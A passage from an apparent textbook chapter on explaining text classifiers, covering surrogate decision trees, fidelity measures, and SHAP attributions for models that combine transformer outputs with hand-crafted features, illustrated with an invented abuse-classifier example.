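Suppose a moderation team wants a surrogate tree for the abuse classifier in the running example. The team runs the classifier on 1,000 messages and records whether it flags each one, along with the number of exclamation marks (E) and listed insults (L). Each message becomes a row in a table, with E and L as inputs and the classifier's decision as the target, so nobody has to label the messages. The team leaves out the transformer score T because a tree with access to T would probably split on it first. The rule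 "flag the message if the transformer score is above 0.5" might be accurate, but it would not explain how the transformer arrives at that score.

CART, the standard algorithm, builds the tree from the top. It tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups purest. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index:

G = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_k²)

Here p₁ to p_k are the shares of the group that the classifier assigns to each of k classes. G is zero if every message in the group has the same predicted class. The gain of a split is the drop in impurity, with each new group weighted by its size:

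gain = G(group) − (n_left / n) × G(left) − (n_right / n) × G(right)

In this invented sample the classifier flags 80 of the 1,000 messages, so G starts at 1 − 0.08² − 0.92² = 0.147. A hundred messages contain a listed insult, and the classifier flags 60 of those and 20 of the other 900. Splitting on L brings the average impurity down to 0.087, a gain of 0.060. Splitting on E would gain only 0.014, because the classifier flags 50 of the 200 messages with exclamation marks and 30 of the 800 without. CART therefore splits on L first and then repeats the search within each group. Among the messages with an insult, exclamation marks turn out to matter a lot, and a second split gives a tree with three leaves:

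| Leaf | Messages | Flagged by the classifier | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed insult | 900 | 20 | don't flag |
| Listed insult, no exclamation mark | 50 | 15 | don't flag |
| Listed insult and exclamation mark | 50 | 45 | flag |

Each leaf predicts the classifier's most common decision for the messages in it. "You are an idiot!!!" ends up in the last leaf, whose path gives the rule "if L ≥ 1 and E ≥ 1, then flag".

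Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure or no useful split remains. Analysts either set a maximum depth or grow a larger tree and prune the splits that barely improve its agreement with the classifier on held-out messages. If the tree also split the 900 messages without insults on E, both new leaves would still predict "don't flag", so pruning that split would change no prediction.

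### Measuring fidelity

For a classification tree t and a classifier f, fidelity is the share of n held-out texts on which the two agree:

fidelity = (1/n) × (number of texts x for which t(x) = f(x))

Fidelity must be measured on new texts because a deep tree can memorise the ones used to fit it. If 1,000 new messages fall into the leaves in the same proportions as before, the tree's predictions match the classifier's on 880 + 35 + 45 = 960 of them, a fidelity of 96%.

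The classifier flags only 8% of messages, so a tree with no splits that never flags anything has a fidelity of 92% and explains nothing. The three-leaf tree has a fidelity of 96%, but it still misses 35 of the 80 messages the classifier flags. Any report of fidelity should therefore give the majority-class baseline, which is the share of messages that receive the classifier's most common prediction. Another option is the F1 score, which Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) use for two-class tasks in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. It combines the share of the classifier's flagged messages that the tree also flags (45 of 80) with the share of the tree's flags that match the classifier's (45 of 50). The three-leaf tree scores 0.69, and the tree that never flags anything scores zero.

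If the target is a number, such as an essay score or the log-odds, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the model's output for text i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's, and ȳ is the model's average output. A surrogate that always returns the average gets an R² of zero, which serves as a baseline. Hemenway and Wolfe used R² to compare several ways of reproducing DeBERTa's essay scores from their 61 features. When they averaged the features into six groups, such as cohesion and grammar, and fitted a linear regression, R² was between 0.33 and 0.57. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, reached 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays, whereas the regression was tested on the essays used to fit it. The regression on six groups would have been much easier to read as an explanation, but it behaved rather differently from DeBERTa.

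A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss the model's gain in accuracy over simpler models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found this in regression tasks, with surrogates that closely matched a neural network. Some predicted the true outcomes worse than linear models fitted directly to the data. On the film reviews of Shanto and colleagues, RoBERTa was only 3.4 percentage points more accurate than a classifier based on word counts, so a surrogate of RoBERTa could in principle have a fidelity of 96.6% and miss the whole gain.

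### Why the target is the prediction

The code for fitting a surrogate tree differs from the code for fitting an ordinary classifier in one argument, the labels. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, gives an example that fits a tree of depth three to a neural network. The code passes the network's predicted labels to the fitting function instead of the original ones. A tree fitted to the original labels would be a second classifier for the same task. It would describe how the human labellers separated abusive messages from harmless ones, and it would stay the same if the team replaced its transformer with another model.

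A surrogate tree differs from a tree fitted to the true labels where the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier flags many harmless messages such as "Congratulations!!!". A surrogate has to reproduce these errors to score well, so it may reveal them by splitting on E. That split would not help a tree fit the true labels.

A rival tree can still agree with the classifier most of the time. If both models are right on 90% of messages, they must agree on at least 80%. Most of this agreement comes from both having learned the same task, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier works.

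### TREPAN and its successors

Surrogate trees are much older than transformers. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that addresses a weakness of ordinary decision trees. Each split divides the data, so the lower splits use few cases. In the running example, the second split already uses only 100 messages. A surrogate tree can use more, because the model it imitates can label any number of new cases. When fewer than 1,000 training cases reach a node, TREPAN generates extra ones that satisfy the conditions above that node, and the network labels them.

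TREPAN also chooses where to grow. It expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. This puts new splits where they can remove the most disagreement. A split may test whether at least m of n conditions hold, and the experiments allowed at most 15 splits per tree.

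Craven and Shavlik tested this on heart disease records, congressional votes and two DNA problems. The extracted trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. On the heart data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and TREPAN's tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary tree fitted to the true labels. So imitating a good model can produce a better tree than learning from a few hundred labelled cases. On one of the DNA problems, the ordinary tree needed 155 splits and TREPAN's needed 10. These counts slightly overstate how much simpler TREPAN's tree is, because an m-of-n split is harder to read than a single test. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) note in *Concept Tree* that a practitioner may struggle to picture every combination of conditions that satisfies an m-of-n split.

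TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, subject to the conditions on the path, so it can generate combinations that never occur, as marginal masking does in SHAP. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data and sample from each node's region. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the extracted tree approaches the one that unlimited data would give. Their trees had higher fidelity than CART's on every dataset they tried, but some margins were small. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, their tree had an F1 score of 0.956 and CART's had 0.949. In a user study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning found the trees at least as easy to work with as other sets of rules.

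These methods need a model that accepts invented rows of features. A final classifier that takes E, L and T will accept them, but a transformer needs text rather than feature values such as "E = 3, L = 2". To get more data for a transformer's surrogate, the team has to find or write more messages, though it doesn't need to label them.

### Depth and instability

A tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves, or 8 at depth three and 1,024 at depth ten. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, note that a tree often has to grow deep and large to imitate a complex model, which defeats the purpose of a readable surrogate. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure readability by average path length, the average number of tests per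 case. For the three-leaf tree this is 1.1, because 900 of the 1,000 messages need only one test. Extra depth cannot separate two messages with identical features, because they always end up in the same leaf.

The rules may depend on chance. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, describe how a small change in the data can alter a split near the top, which changes everything below it. Correlated features make this more likely. If the moderation team also counted words in capitals, which tend to appear in the same messages as exclamation marks, the two features might offer almost the same gain. One sample of messages would then produce a rule about punctuation and another a rule about capitals. Renard and colleagues warn that a surrogate may pick one of several related variables arbitrarily and so give a false impression of simplicity.

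In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) found that averaging many models, each trained on a random part of the data, can substantially stabilise the predictions of an unstable classifier but can make an already stable one less stable. They worked mainly with interview records that help assign causes of death. Averaging is awkward for a surrogate tree because the average of many trees can't be read as a single flowchart.

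Stable predictions don't guarantee stable rules. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), the variables that ordinary decision trees split on varied considerably across subsets of the data, while trees built to represent a random forest used nearly the same variables each time. Both kinds of tree made about equally stable predictions. A team that refits its surrogate every month could therefore publish a different explanation each time even if fidelity stays the same.

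More data can make the splits more stable. Zhou and colleagues use a statistical test to estimate whether a fresh sample would lead to the same split, and they generate more model-labelled cases until that is likely. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two best gains, so halving the difference requires four times as many. Near-ties would require very large samples, so they stop at a fixed maximum and take the current best split. Bastani and colleagues tested the stability of their own method by extracting ten trees from the same diabetes model and comparing them node by node. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes matched, and with 20,000, 67% did. The figures for an older method were 22% and 25%.

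Some of the variation comes from the software. Wu and colleagues found that a standard implementation gave different trees on repeated runs because it makes random choices while searching for splits. They fixed the random seed, which makes the tree reproducible, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

How much this instability matters depends on what the tree is used for. Zhou and colleagues note that if the tree replaces the original model, its rules are a fair account of the decisions made with it, even if chance partly determined the rules. If the tree is meant to explain a transformer that remains in use, a rule that disappears when the tree is refitted on another sample is weak evidence about the transformer.

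### Small trees for groups of similar cases

Since one small tree rarely fits a complex model everywhere, several researchers fit a separate tree to each part of the data. Wu and colleagues let experts define the parts, such as patients who have just had surgery and patients who haven't, and train the neural network so that a small tree can approximate it in each part.

In *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025) use SHAP values to find the groups. XGBoost classifiers are made of many trees, so TreeSHAP can compute their SHAP values quickly. For each training case, they take each feature's largest absolute SHAP value across classes and scale these values so that the top feature gets 1. A clustering algorithm then groups the cases and the features at the same time, so that cases in a group tend to depend on the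 same features. For each group, they fit a shallow tree to XGBoost's predictions, using only features that are important in that group.

To explain a new case, the software computes its SHAP values, assigns it to the most similar group and follows that group's tree. If the tree's prediction differs from XGBoost's, the software returns the SHAP values instead. This is sensible, because a path that leads to a different prediction can't explain XGBoost's.

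They compared this method with two others on 20 datasets. The one closest to text classification is Spambase, with 4,601 emails described by 57 features:

| Method | Trees | Fidelity | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups based on SHAP values | 5 | 0.954 | 3.0 |
| One tree condensed from XGBoost's trees | 1 | 0.947 | 10.0 |
| Groups based on feature values | 3 | 0.928 | 6.6 |

The SHAP-based method had the highest fidelity, alone or tied, on 11 of the 20 datasets. Its advantage over the single tree was not statistically significant, but its paths were much shorter. No majority-class baselines are reported, so fidelity is hard to judge on datasets where one class dominates. Tree depth was chosen by accuracy on the true labels, to match earlier work, and may not be the best depth for fidelity. Pensa (2025) extended the method to random forests in *Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost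 with Shallow Decision Trees*.

The paths are short, but a reader with all five Spambase trees on paper can't tell which one applies to a new email, because that depends on SHAP values that only software can compute. Wu and colleagues insist on regions that people can recognise for this reason. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, accept a similar drawback, because their trees take the results of another explanation method as inputs. They explain a network that classifies linked items, such as papers that cite each other, mostly by the words the items contain. For each item they first compute a minimal set of words that guarantees the prediction, and then fit one shallow tree per class to these sets.

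Of the arrangements described earlier, stacking is the best suited to grouping by SHAP values, provided the final classifier is made of trees, as in Wikipedia's vandalism detector. A transformer that never receives E and L as inputs has no SHAP values for them.

### A path and a SHAP list for the same message

For "You are an idiot!!!", the SHAP values from the previous section were 0.5 for E, 0.75 for L and 2.25 for T, in log-odds. The tree's path is "L ≥ 1 and E ≥ 1". Pensa and colleagues prefer paths because a path gives the range of values that leads to a decision. The SHAP values don't show whether one exclamation mark would have been enough. The path does, but it doesn't rank its conditions or give the effect of any feature it doesn't test.

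Changing a message so that it no longer matches the tree's rule need not change the classifier's decision, because the rule only describes which messages the classifier tends to flag. If the message had no exclamation marks, the tree would not flag it, but the classifier probably still would. When the software masked E in the SHAP calculation, the average log-odds were 1, a 73% probability of abuse.

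SHAP values computed for a surrogate account for the surrogate's prediction, because the calculation never runs the transformer. For example, "You are an idiot, not a genius" has one insult and no exclamation marks, so it falls into the middle leaf, where the classifier flags 30% of messages, compared with 8% overall. With marginal masking, the tree's SHAP values are +29.5 percentage points for L and −7.5 for E, which add up to the difference of 22 points. If the classifier itself gives this message a 70% probability of abuse, those values still exactly account for the tree's 30%, which is too low for the tree to flag the message, but they don't explain the classifier's 70%.

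A close surrogate makes such cases rarer, so Hemenway and Wolfe checked the fidelity of their random forests before interpreting any SHAP values. The forests still left between 5% and 19% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores unexplained, and one result shows how difficult it is to reason from a forest back to the transformer. For the writing trait "Conventions", which covers grammar and mechanics, the features meant to measure grammar received little importance, while cohesion and the number of sentences mattered far more. The SHAP values would look much the same under two explanations. DeBERTa may score grammar partly by how long and well connected an essay is. Or it may respond to grammar itself, but the grammar features, which were simple rules such as a count of missing spaces after punctuation, may have been too crude for the forest to use.

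## What SHAP shows when a transformer is one part of the model

In a combined model, the final classifier takes the transformer's output as an input, so SHAP can attribute part of the prediction to the text without a surrogate. The classifier receives the text as several hundred numbers under fusion and as a single score under stacking. Neither form of input is easy to explain to a reader, though the reasons differ.

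### Embedding dimensions without names

A transformer's embedding is the vector it passes to a final classifier, and each number in that vector is a dimension. SHAP software treats each dimension like any other column in a table. In *Enhancing fake news detection*, Hegde, Bare and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT on news articles, removed its classification layer, and trained XGBoost on the 768 dimensions of the embedding. They used no hand-crafted features, so their model is equivalent to the text half of a fusion model. It classified 99.76% of the test articles correctly. DistilBERT with its own classification layer had already reached 99.72% on validation data, so the case for adding XGBoost depends on interpretability.

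Hegde and colleagues' SHAP plot of the 20 most influential inputs includes "Feature 512" and "Feature 15". High values of both push predictions towards "fake". This may describe XGBoost accurately, but an editor could not use it. To interpret Feature 512, they looked at articles with high values and noticed sensational headlines, emotional adjectives and conspiratorial framing. They suggest that the dimension detects inflammatory language, and leave a full mapping to future work. The evidence is thin. If high values go with "fake" predictions, most articles with high values will be fake, and fake articles in this dataset often have sensational headlines anyway. A better check would compare the articles with high values to fake articles for which Feature 512 is low.

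A single dimension may have no meaning. Suppose a classifier f = h₁ + h₂ has two dimensions. Replacing them with a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂ preserves all the information, and the classifier becomes f = a. Its predictions stay the same, but SHAP now attributes them entirely to a instead of dividing them between h₁ and h₂. DistilBERT's classification layer takes weighted sums of the dimensions, and such a layer works equally well with either pair.

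In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model turns each text into features with names and written definitions, and the ten best are added to the table's original columns. In all three domains, several of these features had higher mean absolute SHAP values than the strongest original column. A person can read the feature names on a chart of these values, but the values don't show how the language model arrived at a feature's value for a particular text.

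### Scoring the text as one group

Ranking the dimensions one by one can make the text look unimportant. If the text contributes 2.25 to the log-odds, as T did in the running example, and this is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each dimension gets about 0.003. The chart would rank the insult count L (0.75) and the exclamation marks E (0.5) far above every text dimension.

The obvious remedy is to report one total for the text. An analyst can add up the 768 separate SHAP values, or make the whole embedding a single player and mask it by swapping in the complete embedding of another message. These two methods can give different totals, because the text and L overlap. In the running example, L adds 1.5 when T is absent and nothing when T is present. Now replace T with 768 dimensions, and keep the outputs the same as before whenever all the dimensions are present or all are absent. The result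 depends on how many dimensions it takes to make L redundant:

| Treatment of the embedding | E | L | Text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 768 players, any one of which makes L redundant | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.998 |
| 768 players, which make L redundant only all together | 0.5 | 1.498 | 1.502 |

If any one of the 768 dimensions is enough to make L redundant, L contributes only when it is added before all of them, which happens in one of every 769 orders. If it takes all 768, L contributes unless it is added last. Both extremes are artificial; a real classifier would probably fall between them, and the chart does not show where. The two methods agree if the final classifier simply adds a contribution from the text to a contribution from the other features.

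Treating the embedding as one player seems the better choice. With E and L, that makes three players, so there are 8 sets to evaluate instead of 2⁷⁷⁰. The swapped-in embedding is always one the transformer produced for a real message, whereas masking single dimensions mixes numbers from several messages into a vector that perhaps no text would produce. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with a and b also leaves the total unchanged.

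A single SHAP value for the whole group hides everything inside it, including which words mattered and whether large effects cancelled out. Adding up the dimensions' separate values instead gives a total that depends on how their signs are handled. If half of the 768 dimensions have a SHAP value of 0.01 and the other half −0.01, the values add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 7.68. Anyone who reports "the importance of the text" this way should therefore state whether they took absolute values before or after adding.

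### One bar for the whole transformer

With stacking, the grouping happens before SHAP runs. The chart for "You are an idiot!!!" has three bars, and the longest is T at 2.25. This bar shows the size of the transformer's contribution but doesn't link it to the word "idiot" or the words around it.

SHAP cannot give those reasons from the final classifier alone, which receives only E, L and T. Any two messages with the same three values get the same chart. "Nobody would miss you" has no exclamation marks, no listed insults and a T of 0.90. If the transformer also gave 0.90 to "Do us all a favour and log off", the two charts would be identical, although the messages have no words in common.

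An analyst who wants to explain the model in familiar terms may be tempted to leave T out. There are two ways to do so:

| Chart | Starts at | E | L | T | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | −2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| T omitted | −2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | not shown | −0.75 |
| T fixed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | not a player | 1.5 |

In the omitted-T chart, the analyst computes all three SHAP values and deletes the bar for T. This hides 2.25 of the 3.5 difference in log-odds between the baseline and the prediction, or 64%. The remaining bars lead to log-odds of −0.75, a 32% probability of abuse, but the model predicts 82%. If the chart also leaves out the start and end values, L looks like the main reason for the decision.

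In the fixed-T chart, every masked version of the message keeps its real transformer score. The calculation therefore starts from log-odds of 1, the classifier's average output when only T is present. E raises this by 0.5 whether or not L is present. L, the insult count, adds nothing in either order, so it has no bar in this chart, although it had the longest bar in the omitted-T chart.

Both charts can be labeled "SHAP" because the Shapley formula works for any list of players and any rule that assigns an output to each set of them. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a study of how SHAP charts display right-to-left languages, gives the formula with the full set of features, N, as an explicit input. Someone has to choose N, because the formula doesn't determine it. In the omitted-T chart, N contains E, L and T, and the two visible bars are correct values from a three-player game.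 In the fixed-T chart, N contains only E and L, and the rule gives the classifier's output with T held at its real value.

A reader can detect the omitted-T chart by adding up its bars, which fall short of the prediction. The bars in the fixed-T chart do add up to the difference between 1 and 1.5, so a reader can tell that T was fixed only from the starting value. The fixed-T chart is still reasonable for some purposes. For example, a team deciding whether to keep maintaining its insult list might want to know what L contributes once the transformer's score is known. For this message, L contributes nothing further.

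### When attribution moves to a model's score

In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) rebuilt a system from a 2023 competition on detecting machine-generated text in English and Spanish. One version was a random forest that used only hand-crafted linguistic features, such as readability and vocabulary variety, and another added class probabilities from a neural network. On the task of telling human from machine text, one measure of vocabulary variety had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.031 in the forest without the probabilities and 0.018 in the forest with them. In the latter, the probability of machine authorship had a value of 0.145.

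The probabilities come from four generative language models, including versions of Qwen and Llama, and a small recurrent network. For each token in the text, the language models calculate how probable it was, how probable the most likely token was, and how uncertain the model was at that point. The recurrent network turns this sequence of numbers into class probabilities. The system also has a fine-tuned transformer, but this forest doesn't use it, so this isn't a case of a fine-tuned transformer dominating an explanation. The setup still resembles stacking in one respect, because each token's probability depends on the words before it, and the forest receives only the final class probabilities.

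The attribution moved for a good reason, because the forest performed much better with the probabilities. On the English test texts, which came from genres missing from the training data, its macro F1 score was 0.427 without them and 0.889 with them. Tossing a coin would give about 0.5, so the SHAP values for the forest without the probabilities were a readable explanation of a model that did worse than a coin toss on these texts.

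The SHAP ranking is consistent with a separate test. When Skurla and colleagues shuffled the probabilities among the texts, macro F1 fell by an average of 0.299 across both languages and two tasks, the second of which was to identify the model that wrote a text. Shuffling the vocabulary features lowered it by only 0.035.

Beyond the ranking, SHAP adds little here. The correlation between the probability of machine authorship and its SHAP value was 0.99, which mostly confirms that the forest's output tracks its strongest input. The figure of 0.145 may understate the network's influence. The two class probabilities always add up to one, so the second column repeats the first and probably receives part of the attribution.

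### Masking words and columns together

To see which words contribute to T's bar, an analyst can treat the message's words as players alongside the columns. Every masked message then has to pass through both the transformer and the final classifier, so the SHAP values cover the whole chain. The shap package had one masker for text and another for tables, but none for both. *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models* (Burton and Al Moubayed, 2023) introduced a joint masker. It replaces absent words with a mask token and absent column values with values from background rows, then puts the inputs into the format the model expects.

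The order of these steps matters for "all-text" models, which receive the columns written out as text. The input for a film might begin "Year: 2010 | Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8". The package's text masker hides runs of neighbouring tokens without regard to column boundaries. In one example it left "Runtime (Minutes): 8", apparently because it hid everything from the 98 through the decimal point in the rating. The model then classified the film with a runtime of eight minutes, and that prediction was used to calculate the SHAP values. Column names and dividers also received SHAP values, although they are the same in every row.

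Burton and Al Moubayed used the joint masker to test how much explanations depend on the model's design. They compared six settings, using nine of the datasets that Shi and colleagues had assembled and four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa and DeBERTa). Three settings were weighted averages of a text model and a table model, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the weight on the text model. The fourth was a stacked ensemble. The last two explained the same all-text model, once with the joint masker and once with the old text masker.

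For each of 100 test cases per dataset, they added up the SHAP values within each text field and ranked the fields and columns by importance. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Comparison | Mean τ |
|---|---|
| Average with 50% text weight and average with 75% | 0.85 |
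| Stack and the three averages | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Same all-text model, old masker and joint masker | 0.46 |
| Stack and all-text model, joint masker | 0.25 |
| Stack and all-text model, old masker | 0.18 |
| Pairs of language models | 0.69 to 0.75 |

The way of combining text and columns clearly affected the rankings more than the choice of language model did. The explanations could all still be right, since a stack and an all-text model are different models and may well rely on different inputs. The 0.46 is more worrying because only the masking changed, while the model and test cases stayed the same.

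The close agreement between language models comes partly from the experimental setup. In four of the six settings, a separate table model also processed the columns. This table model was the same for every language model, so the ranking of the columns could change little. The veterinary study by Burton and colleagues supports this reading. It compared BERT with PetBERT, a version further pretrained on veterinary notes. The two gave similar rankings in the weighted averages, with τ of about 0.8, but τ was only 0.37 in the all-text models, where the language model processed every input.

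Stacked models gave text the least importance relative to the columns. Burton and Al Moubayed suspect this is because the columns enter a stack twice, first through the table model and again as direct inputs to the final classifier. If so, a short bar for text partly reflects how the developers built the stack.

They also checked whether explanations survive retraining. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa four times on a dataset of fake job advertisements, changing only the random seed, and computed SHAP values for the same 1,000 cases each time. They then used a simple linear classifier to predict from the SHAP values which of two versions of the model had produced them. The consistency score is 1 if the linear classifier does no better than chance. The joint masker scored 0.853, which means the linear classifier was right about 57% of the time, and the old masker scored 0.659, which means it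 was right about 67% of the time. This result favours the joint masker, but it comes from one language model and one dataset. Consistency alone also doesn't make an explanation good, because a method that returned the same values for every model would score 1.

### Later uses of joint explanations

In the veterinary study, the joint masker put phrases from clinical notes and facts such as an animal's age on one scale. Burton and colleagues used it to investigate why PetBERT predicted deaths within 28 days better than BERT. One note contained "SCC L", shorthand for a squamous cell carcinoma on the left ear. The phrase pushed PetBERT's model towards predicting death and BERT's towards predicting survival, which they take as a sign that only PetBERT had learned the abbreviation. That may be right, but it can't explain why the models disagreed about this animal, because the phrase pushed each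 model away from its final prediction. By their account, the animal survived, and only PetBERT's model predicted that it would.

*Error Detection for Multimodal Classification* (Bonnier, 2025) similarly avoids assigning Shapley values to unnamed dimensions in fusion models. Decision trees use the fused vector to estimate the probability that the classifier has made a mistake, but the Shapley values are assigned to words and columns, because the software masks these and recomputes the vector each time. The values explain why an error is suspected, not why the classifier chose its class.

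Burton and colleagues say the amount of computation SHAP needs is an obstacle to real-time use in clinics. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a single linear surrogate around each prediction. A penalty on whole groups of coefficients lets the surrogate drop an entire type of input, such as the text, if it contributes little. In tests on questions about images and on chest X-rays with clinical data, the method needed 35 to 67 times fewer runs of the model than strong competing methods. Its score for each type of input is the length of a vector of coefficients, so it doesn't show whether that input raised or lowered the prediction. The scores also don't add up to the prediction as SHAP values do.

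Adding up SHAP values for each type of input helps show where to look next. Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, trained fusion models to predict the spread of four cancers a month ahead, using a Swedish clinical BERT for doctors' notes. They computed SHAP values for single tokens, test results and prescriptions, then added them up by input type. The notes had the largest total for colon and lung cancer, medication for prostate cancer, and demographics and earlier diagnoses for breast cancer.

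A large SHAP total for the notes doesn't show whether the model had picked up subtle signs of disease or a doctor had already written down a suspicion of metastasis. Rugolon and colleagues therefore deleted every sentence that mentioned metastasis or a cancer-stage code and tested the models again. For colon cancer, macro F1 fell from 0.786 to 0.715, so the colon cancer model had relied on such sentences to some extent, although the test set had only about 77 patients. For lung cancer, the score did not change, but Rugolon and colleagues point out that the lung cancer test notes may have contained few such sentences.

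## Why hand-crafted features cannot account for the contextual part

Analysts often use features people understand, such as the number of insults or sentence length, to describe what a transformer responds to. These features can only partly describe it, because texts with the same feature values can get different predictions. Even if the model receives the features alongside the text, its predictions don't determine how much credit each feature should get.

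### Different texts with identical features

An explanation built on hand-crafted features depends only on a text's feature values, so it gives the same answer for any two texts with identical values. This holds for trees, random forests and linear formulas, as well as SHAP values computed for any of them. If the transformer gives the two texts different outputs, the explanation must be wrong about at least one of them.

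"You are an idiot, not a genius" and "You are a genius, not an idiot" contain the same words in a different order, but their transformer scores are 0.95 and 0.10.

Counting the words before the insult would separate the two messages, since the first has three and the second has six. But "Everyone at work thinks you're an idiot" also has six, so it would have the same feature values as the compliment. The team could keep adding features until they recorded every word and its position. Different texts would then always have different feature values, but the features would amount to the text itself, and the explanation would have to work out the label from the full text, as the transformer does.

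A collision doesn't always involve context. "Lunch is at noon" and "Nobody would miss you" both have zero exclamation marks and zero listed insults, but a longer word list might separate them. The idiot and genius messages are a stronger case because no set of word counts can separate them.

### The limit on fidelity

Suppose 100 messages share a profile and the classifier flags 60 of them. A tree has to treat all 100 alike. It agrees with the classifier on 60 if it flags them and on 40 if it doesn't, so no tree built on these features can match more than 60. Applying this to every profile gives a limit on fidelity, the share of texts on which tree and classifier agree:

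fidelity ≤ Σ (n_u / n) × m_u

The sum is over the profiles u. n_u is the number of texts with profile u, n is the total number of texts, and m_u is the share of texts with profile u that receive the classifier's most common prediction for that profile.

The invented sample of 1,000 messages used earlier to fit a surrogate tree has four profiles, if the team records only whether a message contains a listed insult and whether it contains an exclamation mark:

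| Profile | Messages | Flagged by the classifier | Most that any tree can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insult, no exclamation mark | 750 | 15 | 735 |
| No insult, exclamation mark | 150 | 5 | 145 |
| Insult, no exclamation mark | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Insult and exclamation mark | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 960 |

The three-leaf tree already matched the classifier on 960 messages, which was the limit for these two features, so further splits on them could not remove any of the 40 disagreements. To do better, the team would need other features or finer versions of these two, such as the exact number of insults.

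Research on decision trees uses the same bound for a different purpose. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) calls cases with identical features "equivalent points". If their labels differ, any list of rules must misclassify at least the minority. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) applies this bound to trees to skip candidates that cannot beat the best tree found so far. This bound and one other were by far the most effective of those tested, and reduced the search time at least a hundredfold. Both papers count errors against the true labels. Replacing those labels with the classifier's predictions turns the minimum error into a maximum fidelity.

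Scores have a similar limit. For cases with identical features, the best a leaf can do is predict their average, as *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) notes. For the idiot and genius messages the average is 0.525, which is off by 0.425 both times. Over a whole dataset, this gives

R² ≤ 1 − (average variance of the outputs within profiles) / (total variance of the outputs)

These limits are informative when each profile contains many texts. Hemenway and Wolfe used 61 features, including many averages and ratios, so almost every essay probably had its own profile. The formula would then give a limit of 100%, because a profile with one text contains no disagreement. Their random forests left 5% to 19% of the variance unexplained on held-out essays, which is a better guide to the size of the contextual part, though some of that variance may come from missing vocabulary features or from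 the forests themselves.

### Dividing credit between a feature and the text

A combined model can separate the idiot and genius messages because it also receives the transformer's output. The problem is then how to divide the credit. Take a model that adds two contributions to the log-odds:

f = g(x) + h(text)

Here x is the number of listed insults, g is the contribution of that number, and h is the transformer's contribution. Anyone can work out x from the text, so in principle the transformer can too. Suppose g = 2x. We can reduce it to 0.5x and let h absorb the other 1.5x:

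2x + h(text) = 0.5x + [h(text) + 1.5x]

The expression in brackets still depends only on the text, so it is a possible transformer contribution. With made-up values for h, the two versions give:

| Message | x | First version | Second version | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot, not a genius | 1 | 2 + 1 | 0.5 + 2.5 | 3 |
| You are a genius, not an idiot | 1 | 2 − 4 | 0.5 − 2.5 | −2 |
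| Congratulations!!! | 0 | 0 − 4 | 0 − 4 | −4 |

The predictions agree for every possible message. Any other multiple of x would work as well as 1.5x. If h absorbed 5x, g would be −3x, and insults would seem to make a message less abusive.

*Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) describes this as an identifiability problem in models that add a neural network to an ordinary regression. Under the formal definition in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023), the regression part is identified only if no nonzero quantity can be moved from it to the network without changing how well the model fits. In the example, 1.5x can be moved this way, so the regression part is not identified.

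Training settles on one way to divide an effect between a feature's coefficient and the network, but that division may not be sensible. The software paper *deepregression* (2021) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated cases in which y was 2x plus random noise. Plain regression estimated the coefficient of x as 2.01. When a neural network in the same model also received x, the coefficient fell to 0.91 because the network had learned the rest of the effect. Orthogonalization, a constraint that keeps the network from learning the linear effect, brought it back to 2.00. In a second demonstration, the network received a copy of x under another name. The software detects overlap by comparing names, so it didn't apply the constraint, and the coefficient was 1.74. Overlap between a text and its insult count would be even harder to detect, because the text doesn't contain the count as a column.

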